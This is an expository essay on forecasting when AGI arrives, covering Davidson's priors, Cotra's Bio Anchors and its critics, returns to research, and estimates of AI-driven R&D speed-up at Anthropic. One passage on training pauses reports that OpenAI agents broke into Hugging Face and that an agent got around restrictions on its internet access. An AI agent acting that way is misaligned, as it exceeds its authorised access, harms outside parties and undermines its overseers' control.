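His reviewers suggested some less favorable comparisons, including immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold. Davidson answers that projects like these need different inputs. People started on some of them much earlier, few researchers work on them now, and some may be impossible, whereas most experts think AGI is feasible and human beings show that general intelligence can exist. This is a fair reason to treat AGI differently, but it doesn't help much in choosing between 1/300 and 1/1,000. A better test, which Davidson proposed as future work, would be to list the technologies that people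 in 1920 expected to matter, including those that never arrived, and see how well the method would have predicted their outcomes.

Sempere pointed out that we know AGI is highly ambitious partly because 65 years of research haven't produced it, so a forecaster who lowers *f* because AGI is ambitious and then also counts the 65 failures has used the same evidence twice. Davidson thinks AGI could already be called highly ambitious in 1956, since it would automate nearly all labour. But he concedes that knowing about the failures may have influenced his range, in which case his probabilities are too low.

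### Counting effort instead of years

So far the method has counted 1957 and 2020 as equal amounts of effort, although the field was far larger in 2020. Davidson therefore also defines a trial as a 1% increase in the cumulative total of researcher-years spent on AI. Because the increases compound, each doubling of the total takes about 70 trials. A field that grows at a steady rate gets the same number of trials every year, and a faster-growing field gets more.

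He uses percentages because he expects diminishing returns. If each researcher-year were a trial, a forecaster watching an exponentially growing field would be as confident of success next year after a thousand years of failure as she was before, which he finds unreasonable.

To set *f* for these smaller trials, Davidson asks how fast an ordinary field grows. The effective number of researchers in the United States grew by 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2014. He chooses *f* so that, if AI research had grown at that rate, the answers would match those he got by counting years. None of his sources measured the growth in AI researchers directly, so he uses the growth in peer-reviewed AI papers, about 11% a year. At that rate, each calendar year holds as many trials as two and a half ordinary years. The 65 years of failure become 161 ordinary years, the next 16 become 40, and the chance of AGI by 2036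 is

40 / (300 + 161 + 39) = 40/500 = 8%

Fast growth roughly doubles the estimate rather than multiplying it by two and a half, because a faster-growing field has also failed more often. The growth rates in Davidson's sources range from 3% to 21%, which would give a probability between 3% and 11% by 2036. If growth has stayed at 11%, the same calculation from the end of 2026 gives 25/500, or 5%.

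These figures count only human researchers. Including the work that AI agents now do at laboratories such as OpenAI would add trials.

Davidson's third definition of a trial is a 1% increase in the compute used for the largest training run so far. To set *f*, he has to convert growth in compute into growth in research. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given score on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about five and a half halvings. Davidson estimates that total researcher-years doubled about once in that period, so he treats one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of compute. This makes *f* roughly 1 in 6,300 for a 1% rise in compute.

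Davidson starts counting failures from one dollar's worth of computing in 1956. By the time OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020, the largest run had grown by nearly 18 orders of magnitude, which counts as about 4,100 failed trials. For 2036 he assumes that computing will be 100 times cheaper and that the largest run will cost either $100 million or $100 billion. A $100 million run would add about 770 trials and give a 7% chance of AGI, while a $100 billion run would add about 1,470 and give 12%. Three alternative calculations, which start from the amount of computation done by brains or by evolution, give between 12% and 22%. His average for compute is 15%.

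Davidson's overall estimate combines all three definitions, with initial weights he chose by intuition. He gives 30% to each definition and 10% to AGI being impossible, then shifts weight away from any assumption that had made AGI likely by 2020. This gives 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Setting several inputs low at once, including an *f* of 1/1,000 and no weight on compute, gives 1% by 2036. Setting several high gives 18%. The high case includes an *f* of 1/100 and mostly counts failures only from around 2000, when computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable.

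If a forecaster allows that AGI may be impossible, starting with a more optimistic *f* can lower her forecast. Suppose she counts in years and starts with a 20% chance that AGI is impossible. Raising *f* from 1/50 to 1/10 lowers her probability of AGI by 2036 from 7.9% to 5.9%, because the higher *f* makes the absence of AGI so far stronger evidence that it is impossible.

### Trials that nobody ran

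The first trial is hard to take literally, because nobody could have built AGI in 1956, yet the formula gives that year a better chance than any later one. Davidson defends the trials as only a device for spreading probability over the total effort AGI might need. With *f* at 1/300 and *v* at 1, the formula gives a 25% chance that AGI takes less than a century, a 50% chance that it takes less than three centuries, and a 33% chance that it takes more than six. A forecaster can judge whether those figures seem reasonable without believing in the trials. The choice of first trial also matters little, because someone who gives the first trial a 1/10 chance and then sees ten failures has the same beliefs as someone who starts at 1/20 and has seen none.

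But the distribution could still have the wrong shape. AGI probably needs several separate achievements, which would have made success in the early decades close to impossible. Davidson tests this by splitting AGI into independent parts, each with its own first-trial probability, and requiring all of them. He keeps the chance of AGI within the first century of research at 25%. The chance by 2036 then rises from 4.2% with one part to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred, because less of the 25% falls in the early decades and more falls later in the century.

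The rise depends on keeping the 25% fixed. Davidson says he had already allowed for AGI's many parts when he chose 1/300, but someone who hadn't should lower the 25% first.

It also depends on not knowing how many parts are left. Suppose we knew that three independent parts were still unsolved at the end of 2020, after 64 years of work on each. Even if we use Laplace's generous rule and give each a 20% chance by 2036, the chance of solving all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%. This is a much stronger argument against early AGI than the years of failure are, but it works only if the parts are unrelated. Under that assumption, a field that had solved 997 parts out of a thousand would have no more reason to expect success on the last three than if it had solved none. So someone making this argument has to say which parts are missing and why progress on the others doesn't help, and the forecaster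 in isolation can't do either.

### What the prior is good for

The figure of 2.6% for the ten years after 2026 doesn't depend on how capable AI systems are. Davidson deliberately left out that evidence, though he acknowledges that some people consider it the most important we have. In 2021 he thought that leaving it out made his near-term probabilities too high, because AI systems were so far from AGI. As a simple correction, he suggested ruling out AGI before some later year. If nobody has built it by 2025, for example, his central estimate for 2036 falls from 8% to 4.6%. Nobody had built it by then, but AI systems have also improved a great deal since 2021, and his method ignores that too.

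The method also can't distinguish between similar definitions of AGI. Davidson admits that his judgments about *f* might not change if AGI were defined as something slightly easier or harder to achieve, so his 8% can't be used to settle disputes about when different versions of AGI will arrive.

A forecaster can use the calculation as a starting point and to work out how strong other evidence must be. A probability of 10/380 means odds of 37 to 1 against AGI by 2036. To reach even odds, she needs evidence that is 37 times as likely if AGI is coming by 2036 as if it isn't. If she starts from the 5% that comes from counting researcher-years, she needs evidence that is 19 times as likely, and she can't include the growth in the number of researchers, because the 5% already accounts for it.

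The decades of research since 1956 without AGI don't by themselves justify a probability close to zero. A sceptic who wants one that low also has to argue that AGI always looked like a project of many centuries, or that today's systems lack something research is unlikely to supply in time.

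## Estimating how much computing AGI requires

Davidson's method spreads probability over all the amounts of work that AGI might need. A forecaster can also try to estimate the amount directly, in units of compute, starting from how much calculation a human brain does or how much went into producing one.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces this approach to Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Moravec used the brain's operations per second, which is roughly the compute needed to run a mind. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, widely known as Bio Anchors, instead estimated the compute needed to train transformative AI.

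### Cotra's anchors

There is no single obvious way to turn a brain into a training requirement, so Cotra used six hypotheses, or anchors, which Epoch AI describes in a summary of her report:

- The lifetime anchor is the compute a human brain performs between birth and the age of 32.
- The evolution anchor is the compute that nervous systems have performed since the first neurons evolved.
- Three neural network anchors assume an AI model with the brain's processing power, and use scaling laws to estimate how much training it needs.
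- The genome anchor ties the size of the model to the amount of information in the human genome.

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to calculate. Erdil estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. A person has lived for about a billion seconds by age 30, so the total is about 10²⁴ operations. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 10²³.

The neural network anchors differ in their horizon, meaning how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. This takes almost no time for a model that predicts the next word, but might take a year for one learning to run a company. Suppose a brain-sized model does 10¹⁵ operations per second and needs 10¹⁴ trials (both made-up round numbers). Training then takes 10²⁹ operations with one-second trials, 3.6 × 10³² with one-hour trials, and about 3 × 10³⁶ with one-year trials.

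Cotra spread 90% of her probability over the six anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low.

### From a requirement to a date

She then projected that hardware prices would fall, spending would rise and algorithms would improve. Scott Alexander's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), puts her yearly growth rates at roughly 1.3 times for computing per dollar, 1.4 for spending and 1.3 for algorithms. Together, these multiply effective compute by about 2.4 each year.

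Alexander describes the distance from GPT-3 to AGI as about twelve orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows by a factor of 2.4 a year, or about 0.37 of an order of magnitude, covering that distance takes 32 years and AGI arrives in 2052. Cotra's full model is more elaborate but gives a similar result. Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, reports the model's median as about 2050, with roughly a 15% chance by 2036. By 2022 she had shortened her own median to 2040.

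### Why the date now looks too late

We can't yet say that a median of 2050 was wrong, but we can check the growth rates behind it. Alexander takes the actual rates from work by John Crox, who used Epoch's data. The physical compute in the largest training runs grew about 3.6 times a year and algorithms improved about 3 times a year, so effective compute grew 10.7 times. (Alexander also says that Cotra expected 3.6 times a year in total. This seems to be a slip, since her rates multiply to 2.4 and 3.6 is the measured growth in physical compute.)

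Keeping the distance at twelve orders of magnitude, and assuming that each growth rate stays constant, we can see how much each error matters:

| Growth rates | Growth in effective compute per year | Years needed | Date, counting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 2.4 times | 32 | 2052 |
| Cotra's, with algorithms corrected | 5.5 times | 16 | 2036 |
| Cotra's, with physical compute corrected | 4.7 times | 18 | 2038 |
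| Both corrected | 10.7 times | 12 | 2032 |

Alexander attributes the error in Cotra's forecast to algorithmic progress. She expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year, but they improved by 200%. He thinks her estimates of spending and hardware prices were close. But her combined error on physical compute is almost as large, because small errors in the same direction multiply and because she didn't account for longer training runs.

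He also reports that Davidson's later takeoff model, which adds AI's own contribution to research, gives AGI in 2030 with the measured growth rates. In Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), however, the growth rates alone moved the model's date for full automation of the economy only from 2040 to late 2034. To reach 2030, Crox also cut the compute requirement by a factor of five thousand, from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³². He judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and used Davidson's estimate of how much more compute it takes to automate all of them. Much of the correction therefore came from a judgment about present capability, which Crox admits is the more debatable of his two changes.

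### How fast algorithms improve

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model. She relied mostly on the OpenAI study of ImageNet that Davidson also used. In that study, the compute needed halved about every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. The only other systematic study she knew of was consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

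She then lowered the rate to 1.3 because she reasoned that researchers can work directly on a fixed benchmark, but nobody could yet test whether a new algorithm reduced the computing needed to train a transformative model. If she had kept the rate at 1.7, the calculation above would give about 2045, so most of the error came from the study itself. Alexander says this is because the ImageNet benchmark was an easy task, and later research found algorithmic progress to be up to ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones.

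Most later estimates are that algorithms improve by a factor of close to 3 a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three, with halving times of six, seven and a half, and eight months. The fastest is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that the yearly improvement could be ten times or more, and warns that all the estimates depend on limited data and dubious statistical assumptions. AI companies don't assign compute to algorithms at random, which can bias the estimates. If the companies with the best algorithms also have the most compute, some of the improvement due to algorithms will be attributed to hardware, and the estimate will be too low. It will be too high if companies with poor algorithms make up for them with extra compute.

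This second problem may affect the highest estimate. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds that, among models from 2023 to 2025, the compute needed to match a level of ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. A commenter on the paper's LessWrong copy objects that the result depends on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, two models whose developers are widely believed to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms, which would make almost any later model look efficient by comparison.

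If physical compute keeps growing by a factor of 3.6 a year, effective compute would reach the end of Cotra's twelve orders of magnitude in 2034 if algorithms improve by a factor of 2 a year, and around 2028 if they improve by a factor of 10. However, all of these studies measure how quickly compute requirements fall for capabilities that AI already has. Cotra's worry was about a system that nobody has trained, so no one can measure how quickly its compute requirements are falling.

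Alexander quotes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who complained that Cotra's model used single values instead of ranges for quantities like these, which made its results look more certain than they were. According to Alexander, the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast.

### Whether the brain is any guide

Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021) objects to the anchors themselves. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would date AGI to the year when a computer could first draw 20 watts, because brains and computers use power so differently. Yudkowsky thinks the same reasoning applies to the number of operations a brain performs. If a machine will use compute differently from a brain, we can't infer from the brain's compute how much the machine will need or when AGI will arrive.

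*Open Thread 422*, another of Alexander's posts, relays a more specific version of this complaint from David Schneider-Joseph. Cotra estimated that AI algorithms were about two and a half orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain. Her reference points included comparisons of dialysis machines with kidneys and of solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph points out that most of these comparisons would have given nearly the same answer twenty years earlier or later, so they contain almost no information about AI in 2020.

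Alexander responds to doubts about the anchors by arguing that the highest and lowest cancel out, so the date barely changes if we keep only the human-brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days. *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* replies that averaging helps only when the process that produces the guesses is sound. Its example is an economist whose forecast for the prime minister includes a 10% chance of the Second Coming and a 10% chance that generous aliens arrive. The two may cancel out in the average, but the prime minister would be right to distrust the other 80% of the forecast. The post considers the evolution anchor unsound because more than 90% of the computation it counts took place in nematodes, which are tiny worms.

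Including the worms does little harm if the evolution anchor is only an upper bound, because it raises the bound and so makes the claim more cautious. Including them is harder to defend if the anchor is an estimate of how much computing AGI will need, and Cotra used it that way too when she assigned it some of her probability.

Alexander's attempt to narrow the anchors also has a problem, because it treats two different horizons as the same. He says METR's time horizons rule out the shortest anchor, since AI can already do tasks that take people seconds and still isn't AGI. But METR measures how long a task takes a person, while Cotra's horizon is how long a model waits for feedback in training. Language models learned mostly by predicting the next word, which gives feedback almost immediately, and they can now do tasks that take people hours. If anything, this suggests that short-horizon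 training is less limited than Cotra feared.

The two posts also disagree about whether Yudkowsky was right to expect a change of method that would make the calculation obsolete. From 2024, developers got large gains from letting models compute for longer while answering. Alexander calls this a kink in the trend, too small to count as a new paradigm. *Contra Alexander's half-defence* says this change is exactly what Yudkowsky had in mind. It estimates that GPT-5 used at most about ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Even a small kink means that training compute alone no longer measures how much computing goes into a model's abilities.

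### Bounds in place of a date

Karnofsky (2021) concedes a great deal to the critics in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He says that Cotra's method treats transformative AI as the product of one enormous trial-and-error training run, with compute as the only major obstacle, and that he expects neither assumption to be true. Unlike a climate model, which tries to include every major influence on temperature, Bio Anchors leaves out factors that will almost certainly matter, such as how hard it is to collect training data for the most difficult tasks.

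Karnofsky thinks Cotra's forecast can still show which probabilities are hard to defend. Cotra projects that by 2060 developers will be able to afford about the largest training runs anyone could imagine needing, and they will have had forty years to solve the other problems. Karnofsky therefore has trouble understanding anyone who puts the chance of transformative AI by then below 25% or above 75%. His limits for 2036 are 10% and 50%. For 2100 they are about one in three and 90%, and his own estimate is two in three.

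*Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* adds that the argument doesn't assume AGI will come from today's deep learning. This answers half of Yudkowsky's objection well. If brute-force training would work by 2060, discovering a method that needs less computing can only bring AGI forward, so unknown methods don't weaken the claim that AGI will probably have arrived by then, though they do weaken any claim that it won't arrive much sooner. Yudkowsky expected AGI before 2050 for roughly this reason. He thought either deep learning would succeed early or people would have decades to find something better.

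Daniel Kokotajlo, who later helped found the AI Futures Project, criticized the 2036 limit in the comments on Karnofsky's post. He argued that AI powerful enough to put events beyond human control now had several possible routes, so forecasting no such AI by 2036 meant predicting that all of them would fail. Karnofsky replied that someone could have listed several routes in 1970 or 1990 too. Kokotajlo answered that fifteen years earlier the only route had been an unprecedented breakthrough, whereas by 2021 there were scaling laws and models approaching the size of a brain.

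Kokotajlo's view has held up better so far. One of Karnofsky's reasons for staying under 50% was that developers would probably not have enough compute by 2036 to train models on long tasks. At the measured rates, growth would cover Cotra's twelve orders of magnitude by about 2032. Sarma and colleagues report that the central dates from compute-based models now fall in the 2030s. Bounds leave more room for error than a single date, but Karnofsky derived his from the same growth rates, so an error in those rates shifts the bounds too.

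### Searching for an unknown algorithm

Erdil forecasts the discovery of a learning algorithm as good as the human brain's. The brain shows that, with the right algorithm, about 10¹⁵ operations per second, 10²⁴ operations of training and one lifetime's data are enough for any cognitive task a person can do. AI developers already have that much computing power, and on most tasks the data as well, but they lack the algorithm. Evolution produced one, and Erdil calculates from the laws of thermodynamics that the evolutionary process can't have used more than about 10⁴⁵ operations.

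Erdil guesses that people have so far used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations on AI. He assumes that the total needed to find the algorithm is log-uniform between the amount already used and 10⁴⁵, so each order of magnitude in that range is equally likely to be the one where the search succeeds. If the total so far is 10³⁰, fifteen orders of magnitude remain. A thousandfold rise in cumulative compute by 2030 would cover three of them, so the chance of success by then would be 3/15, or 20%. If the total so far is 10²⁶, the chance is 3/19, or about 16%. Erdil halves the 20% to allow for mistakes in the model, which gives his figure of at least 10% by 2030. He says "at least" because developers could also use a worse algorithm and more compute to train and run it, as he expects them to do with the first human-level systems.

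Each failure makes the next success more likely in this calculation, but less likely in Davidson's formula. If the first thousandfold increase fails, twelve orders of magnitude remain, and the chance that the next thousandfold increase succeeds rises to 3/12, or 25%. The difference arises because Erdil is certain that 10⁴⁵ operations are enough, so each failure leaves a smaller range of possible requirements.

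That certainty is open to question because evolution may have been lucky, and repeating its search might then need far more than 10⁴⁵ operations. We couldn't infer from our own existence that success was likely, because we could only find ourselves on a planet where evolution had succeeded. The ceiling could also be much too high, since researchers don't search blindly. If 10⁴⁰ operations were certainly enough, the chance of AGI by 2030 would be 3/10. It is also unclear how much of the compute Erdil counts is used for search, because training and running a model with a known algorithm may do little to find a better one.

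AI training has already used more than the 10²⁴ operations in a human upbringing. GPT-4's training used about 3 × 10²⁵, or thirty times as many, and GPT-4 was not AGI. Forecasters can therefore no longer explain AI's weaknesses by saying that it has less computing to learn with than a child does, and Erdil concludes that in many areas the algorithms are still worse than the brain's. Turning the brain's compute into a date for AGI would require knowing how much worse they are, which can't be derived from the brain. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* argues that AI's measured progress is now better evidence than a comparison with the brain, so the AI Futures Project bases its compute requirement on time horizons instead.

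## How much progress additional research effort buys

To turn an estimate of the research or compute that AGI needs into a date, a forecaster has to assume that extra effort yields progress at some known rate and that people will keep supplying the effort. Economists have studied that rate for decades, though mostly in fields other than AI.

### Why steady progress takes growing effort

Economists often describe research with an idea-production equation. Applied to AI, it is

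growth rate of *A* = θ × *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

*A* is the efficiency of AI software, or how much ability developers get from a unit of compute. *R* is yearly research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the scale. λ measures how well people work in parallel. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress, while a lower λ means researchers partly duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as *A* rises.

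For *A* to grow at a steady rate, research effort has to rise just fast enough to compensate as new ideas get harder to find. *A* then doubles λ/β times for each doubling of effort, and this ratio is the returns to research.

If λ and β are both 1, returns are 1, and efficiency doubles every year as long as effort does. With these values, efficiency is proportional to all the effort ever spent, so doubling it requires doubling that total. A field whose effort has always doubled yearly has done only about 1.4 years' worth of work at its current pace. If effort then stays flat, the next doubling of efficiency takes 1.4 years, the one after that 2.9 years, and the third 5.8 years.

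*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compares research effort with results in several industries. Its best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. That pace held roughly steady from 1971 to 2014, but the research effort behind it grew 18-fold, so each researcher in 2014 contributed about an eighteenth as much to the growth rate as one in 1971.

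The returns were still very high. Research effort rose 18-fold, which is just over four doublings, while the number of transistors doubled more than twenty times. That is a return of about 5 doublings of transistors for each doubling of effort. For the US economy as a whole, the same study's figures imply returns of only about a third. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, so a forecaster who knows that this is also happening in AI still needs to know how much harder they are getting to find.

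### Estimates for AI software

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that doubling research effort has generally more than doubled software efficiency. They rely on estimates from computer vision, reinforcement learning, linear programming and programs that solve logic problems. In later work with Tom Houlden, Davidson used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 doublings of AI software efficiency per doubling of research effort, with a median of 1.2. Without more effort, progress would fade quickly in some fields within this range and barely slow at first in others.

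All four fields are far narrower than the general abilities that AGI needs, and the data cover only ten years for computer vision and four for reinforcement learning. A narrow field may run out of good ideas sooner than a broad one, which would make these estimates too low for AI in general. But researchers tend to choose fields where progress was easy to measure, and progress may also have been easier to make in those fields, which would make the estimates too high. Over a few years of steady growth, it is also hard to tell whether ideas are getting harder to find or researchers are getting in each other's way.

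A more basic difficulty is deciding what counts as effort. Suppose algorithms improve threefold a year. If effort grows by 11% a year, the rate at which AI papers grew in Davidson's data, returns are above 10. But researchers also need compute to run experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

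software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

If labour grows by 11% and R&D compute grows fourfold each year, combined effort about doubles annually, and returns fall to about 1.6. These inputs are rough and come from different periods, and nobody outside the companies knows how fast R&D compute has grown. Still, counting compute as well as labour cuts the estimated returns from 10 to about 1.6, which leads to a very different forecast.

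### Whether effort can keep growing

Most of the growth in research effort comes from machines. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that total human research effort, across all fields, grows by less than 5% a year. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute each year as the year before, and that investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year for a decade.

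Investment can't grow at that rate for long. If companies spent, say, $500 billion on hardware in one year and multiplied it by 2.5 every year, after six years they would be spending about as much as the whole world economy produces. In the shorter term, there is money for more growth. Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025. Early in 2026 it was growing at an annualised rate of 8 times. Much of that acceleration came from Anthropic making up a larger share of the total, so it will continue only if Anthropic keeps growing about tenfold a year as it gets bigger.

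Supplies of chips and electricity limit how large training runs can get. In 2024, Epoch's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated that developers could probably find enough of both for a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030, about 10,000 times what it estimates GPT-4 used. If training runs grow 3.6 times a year from GPT-4's release in 2023, they will reach that size around 2030, so the trend could probably continue until then, but not necessarily afterwards.

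Genewein and colleagues argue that even if investment stopped growing, cheaper hardware and better algorithms would still cut the cost of running a given AI workload at least fourfold a year, or a millionfold in ten years. This treats algorithmic progress as independent of effort, but under the idea-production equation, progress would slow once effort stopped growing. The table below assumes that λ is 1 and that effort grew just fast enough to sustain a threefold annual improvement in algorithms, then stopped growing.

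| Returns to research | Improvement in the first year of flat effort | Improvement over ten years of flat effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 5 times |
| 1 | 2.1 times | 12 times |
| 2 | 2.4 times | 42 times |
| 5 | 2.7 times | 335 times |

If the threefold rate continued for ten years, the improvement would be about 59,000 times. Even with returns as high as those for Moore's law, flat effort gives less than a hundredth of that. Over the first year, however, the slowdown would be hard to notice. (Flat spending would not mean completely flat effort, since the same budget would buy more experiments as hardware got cheaper, so these figures are somewhat pessimistic for a company that merely froze its budget.)

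Companies may also choose to pause training. OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models and said training would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks over the summer.

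A pause of a few weeks moves a forecast by roughly the same amount. A lasting slowdown across the industry would matter far more, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for one in September. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the idea, while President Trump and Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, opposed it. Projections of research effort several years ahead therefore depend partly on political predictions.

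### AI as a source of effort

Research effort could keep growing without many more researchers if AI did the work. Anthropic publishes an index of the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads" under human supervision. That share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, though Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

The share of research work that AI does differs from how much it speeds up progress. If Claude took over 26% of the work and Anthropic's staff spent all the time they saved on the other 74%, the company would get through 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as much work. The effect could be larger, because AI also helps with work it doesn't lead, or smaller, if Claude mostly leads projects that nobody would otherwise have bothered with. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic thought AI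 was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

Three months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave a higher estimate of the speed-up, 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, where they had access to internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into a single number. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), the index for Anthropic's models had been rising by about 15 points a year until October 2025, and then rose by about 29.

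The increase since August comes partly from which models METR counted. The blogger Zvi recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's own documents for two recent models had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times and then about 1.7 times. METR got 1.9 by including newer models that Anthropic had not released. Someone who looked only at public models could reasonably have concluded that progress had jumped once, with the Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old pace. METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

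The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 leaves out some of the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would make the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also acknowledges that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure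 were 1.3 or 3 times.

Measurements of individual workers point the same way, but they disagree about the size of the effect:

- In informal polls on Slack in October, Anthropic employees using its best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same factor.
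- In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI tools, but put the increase in the value of the work at only 1.4 to 2 times.
- Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's claim that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. He calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. This assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.
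- METR has also run experiments on how much AI speeds up software developers. In February, METR (2026) warned that its latest estimate was probably too low, because developers were keeping back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most.

Exaggeration may not explain the whole gap between 12 times and 2 times. In Greenblatt's model, 12 times the research labour with the same R&D compute would make progress 12^0.55, or about 3.9, times as fast. Doubling the pace takes only 3.5 times the labour. The same calculation works for OpenAI's 5.7 agent workdays per human workday. If an agent's workday is worth as much as a researcher's, total labour is 6.7 times what people supply alone, and progress is about 2.9 times as fast. If it is worth a tenth as much, progress is only 1.3 times as fast.

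### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, and stresses how uncertain that guess is. If the pace has doubled, this guess implies that without AI Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

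Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind the 80% because Anthropic, which had the right to redact METR's report, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could help other companies go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, partly because the report relied on a weak survey of Anthropic's own staff.

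Tadepalli argues that 80% is too high. Companies need compute for experiments as well as for training. If AI makes researchers faster, they have more ideas to test, so Anthropic has a strong incentive to buy R&D compute in proportion. Allowing for this, Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

In Greenblatt's model, doubling both labour and R&D compute doubles the pace of progress, and labour contributes 55% of the effect (on a logarithmic scale). If METR's 80% covers both AI labour and the compute Anthropic bought to accompany it, then on a simple calculation AI labour alone accounts for 0.55 × 80%, or 44%.

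This objection depends on how much R&D compute Anthropic added. Its R&D compute was presumably growing before October 2025 too, and only growth above the old trend can explain a faster pace. AI arguably still caused the whole 80%, since Anthropic would not have needed the extra compute without it. But the role of compute matters for a forecast. If half of the speed-up needs ever more R&D compute, that half depends on the same money, chips and electricity as the rest of AI development.

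### Whether faster research keeps getting faster

A faster pace in one year doesn't necessarily last. In the earlier example of a field with returns of 1, effort and efficiency both double every year. If AI suddenly doubled the effort, which then kept doubling yearly, progress would at first be twice as fast as before. It would be only a third faster after one year and a seventh faster after two, because the field would have used up the easier ideas sooner. Effort would have to quadruple every year, instead of doubling, to keep progress at twice the old pace.

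AI might supply that growth, since better AI systems are better researchers. Suppose AI did all the research, and the amount of useful AI labour rose in proportion to *A*. The growth rate would then be proportional to *A*^(λ−β), so progress would keep accelerating if returns were above 1 and slow down if they were below 1. Forecasters therefore argue over whether returns are 0.8 or 1.2, a difference that would otherwise be minor.

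The need for R&D compute raises the threshold. If labour has an exponent of 0.55 and R&D compute is fixed, better AI accelerates progress only if β is below 0.55, so returns to labour and compute together must be above about 1.8. Growth in R&D compute would lower the threshold. Greenblatt's exponents are uncertain, and AI might learn to get more from each experiment, so 1.8 is only an illustration.

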